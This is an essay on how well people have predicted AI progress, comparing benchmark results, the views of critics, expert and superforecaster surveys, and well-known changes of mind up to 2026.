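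Scores on FrontierMath have also risen sharply. The best system solved about 5% of its hardest tier in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The two figures therefore come from slightly different tests, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-4 in 2023, that length was about 3.5 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it was at least 16 hours, although METR says it cannot reliably measure anything longer with its present tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimate for Mythos was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most jobs also lack the clear goals and quick feedback of a test.

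These scores refute the claim that systems built on language models cannot solve unfamiliar puzzles or do advanced mathematics. They are weaker evidence against the claims that the systems are unreliable or cannot cope with the physical world, because the tests were not designed to assess either claim.

### Critics who have not changed their minds

LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. He thinks a machine needs an internal model of how the world works to predict the results of its actions. If someone built a very capable machine from language models and other parts, both sides could claim to be right. Today's leading systems already train on images and by trial and error, so they are not the text-only machines he criticised in 2022.

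Marcus predicted that nobody would reach artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027, and in September he disputed claims that Astra had done so. He also expects humanoid household robots to remain "all demo and very little product". This prediction is easier to check because robot sales can be counted.

Brooks now objects that a language model learns which words are likely to come next, and so produces something that sounds like an answer whether or not it is true. When he asked ChatGPT for help with a programming job, it recommended functions that did not exist. He acknowledges that specialised programming assistants have improved greatly since then. He attributes their success to the restrictions that companies build around the models, and expects most of the progress over the next ten years to come from such restrictions.

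Companies train robots largely to recognise and copy movements, and he thinks they neglect force and inertia. A robot that helps someone out of a bath has to support a shifting weight, so better language or vision would not be enough. The benchmark results above are not evidence for or against this argument.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at its 2022 tournament. For the Mathematical Olympiad and three other benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. But the forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024. It actually cost $7.50. Across all the questions resolved so far, individual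 forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, which mildly supports Kurzweil's general method over short periods.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. However, the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three.

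The panel's forecast was closer in spring 2026. Its experts expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos.

Yet the same panel does not expect general AI soon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panellists will agree it exists before 2100. If that happens, the median forecast year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The demanding definition requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least nine-tenths of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

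A forecaster could underestimate test scores and still be right about 2050, because doing well on tests is much easier than meeting that definition. The experts' mistakes about benchmarks are a reason to move their date somewhat earlier, but we can't tell from them how much earlier. The middle half of the experts' forecasts already runs from 2039 to 2065.

### Changes of mind

Several well-known people changed their minds in 2023. Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* contains the failed prediction about chess, had thought machines that rival human thought were too far off to worry about. Then he saw machines do one thing after another that he had thought only a mind could do. In a podcast interview that summer, he said recent systems had overturned some of his deepest beliefs and that he feared they would soon eclipse people.

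Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. In other interviews he explained his change of mind by saying that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them all by copying connection strengths, while people can share knowledge only slowly, through language. Language models also seemed to hold far more knowledge than any person with far fewer connections than a human brain, so he suspected that their way of learning might be better than the brain's.

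Geoffrey Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, many of whom now use AI. He predicted how well programs would read scans more accurately than he predicted what would happen to the profession.

Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate in July 2023 that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could come within a few years or decades. He attributed the change to the surprisingly rapid progress of systems such as ChatGPT. All three had accepted that very capable machines might arrive soon, which made the existing arguments about AI risk seem urgent, but none had discovered a new argument that AI would be hostile.

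In 2025 Chollet also shortened his forecast for general AI, from about ten years to about five. He had called an intelligence explosion implausible in 2017 and spent years criticising language models, mainly because they could not adapt to unfamiliar problems while working on them. He changed his forecast because newer systems could do this.

The superforecasters have shifted more gradually. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Their average rose from 7.5 to 7.9, and their most common answer changed from a "technology of the decade" to a "technology of the century". The experts' average rose from 7.9 to 8.1.

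### What the scores leave out

Some of the most quoted claims are too vague to score. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He implied that the problem was very remote but gave no date. Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that controlling AI agents is already a practical problem. Ng's remark looks worse now, but it is not strictly wrong, because he was talking about killer robots, which have not arrived. Marcus's claim in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall" is similarly hard to score, because he can always say that a particular weakness is the wall.

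People also remember the most embarrassing failures and forget the rest. Critics like to quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Proponents prefer the story of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who mocked the state of computer chess and then lost to a chess program in 1967. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined Dreyfus's criticism in full in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and thought he had been right about several problems that held up AI for years, while AI experts in general had been far too confident.

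Even the definite predictions in the table are a small and uneven sample, partly because cryonicists seldom give dates.

A critic can be badly wrong about what AI can do and still be right that it will not kill everyone. In Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate, only the first step, which he put at 65%, was about what people will be able to build. Raising that step alone to 100% increases his overall risk estimate from about 5% to 8%. Benchmark scores are little evidence about the other five steps. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its forecasters' accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their estimates of existential risk.
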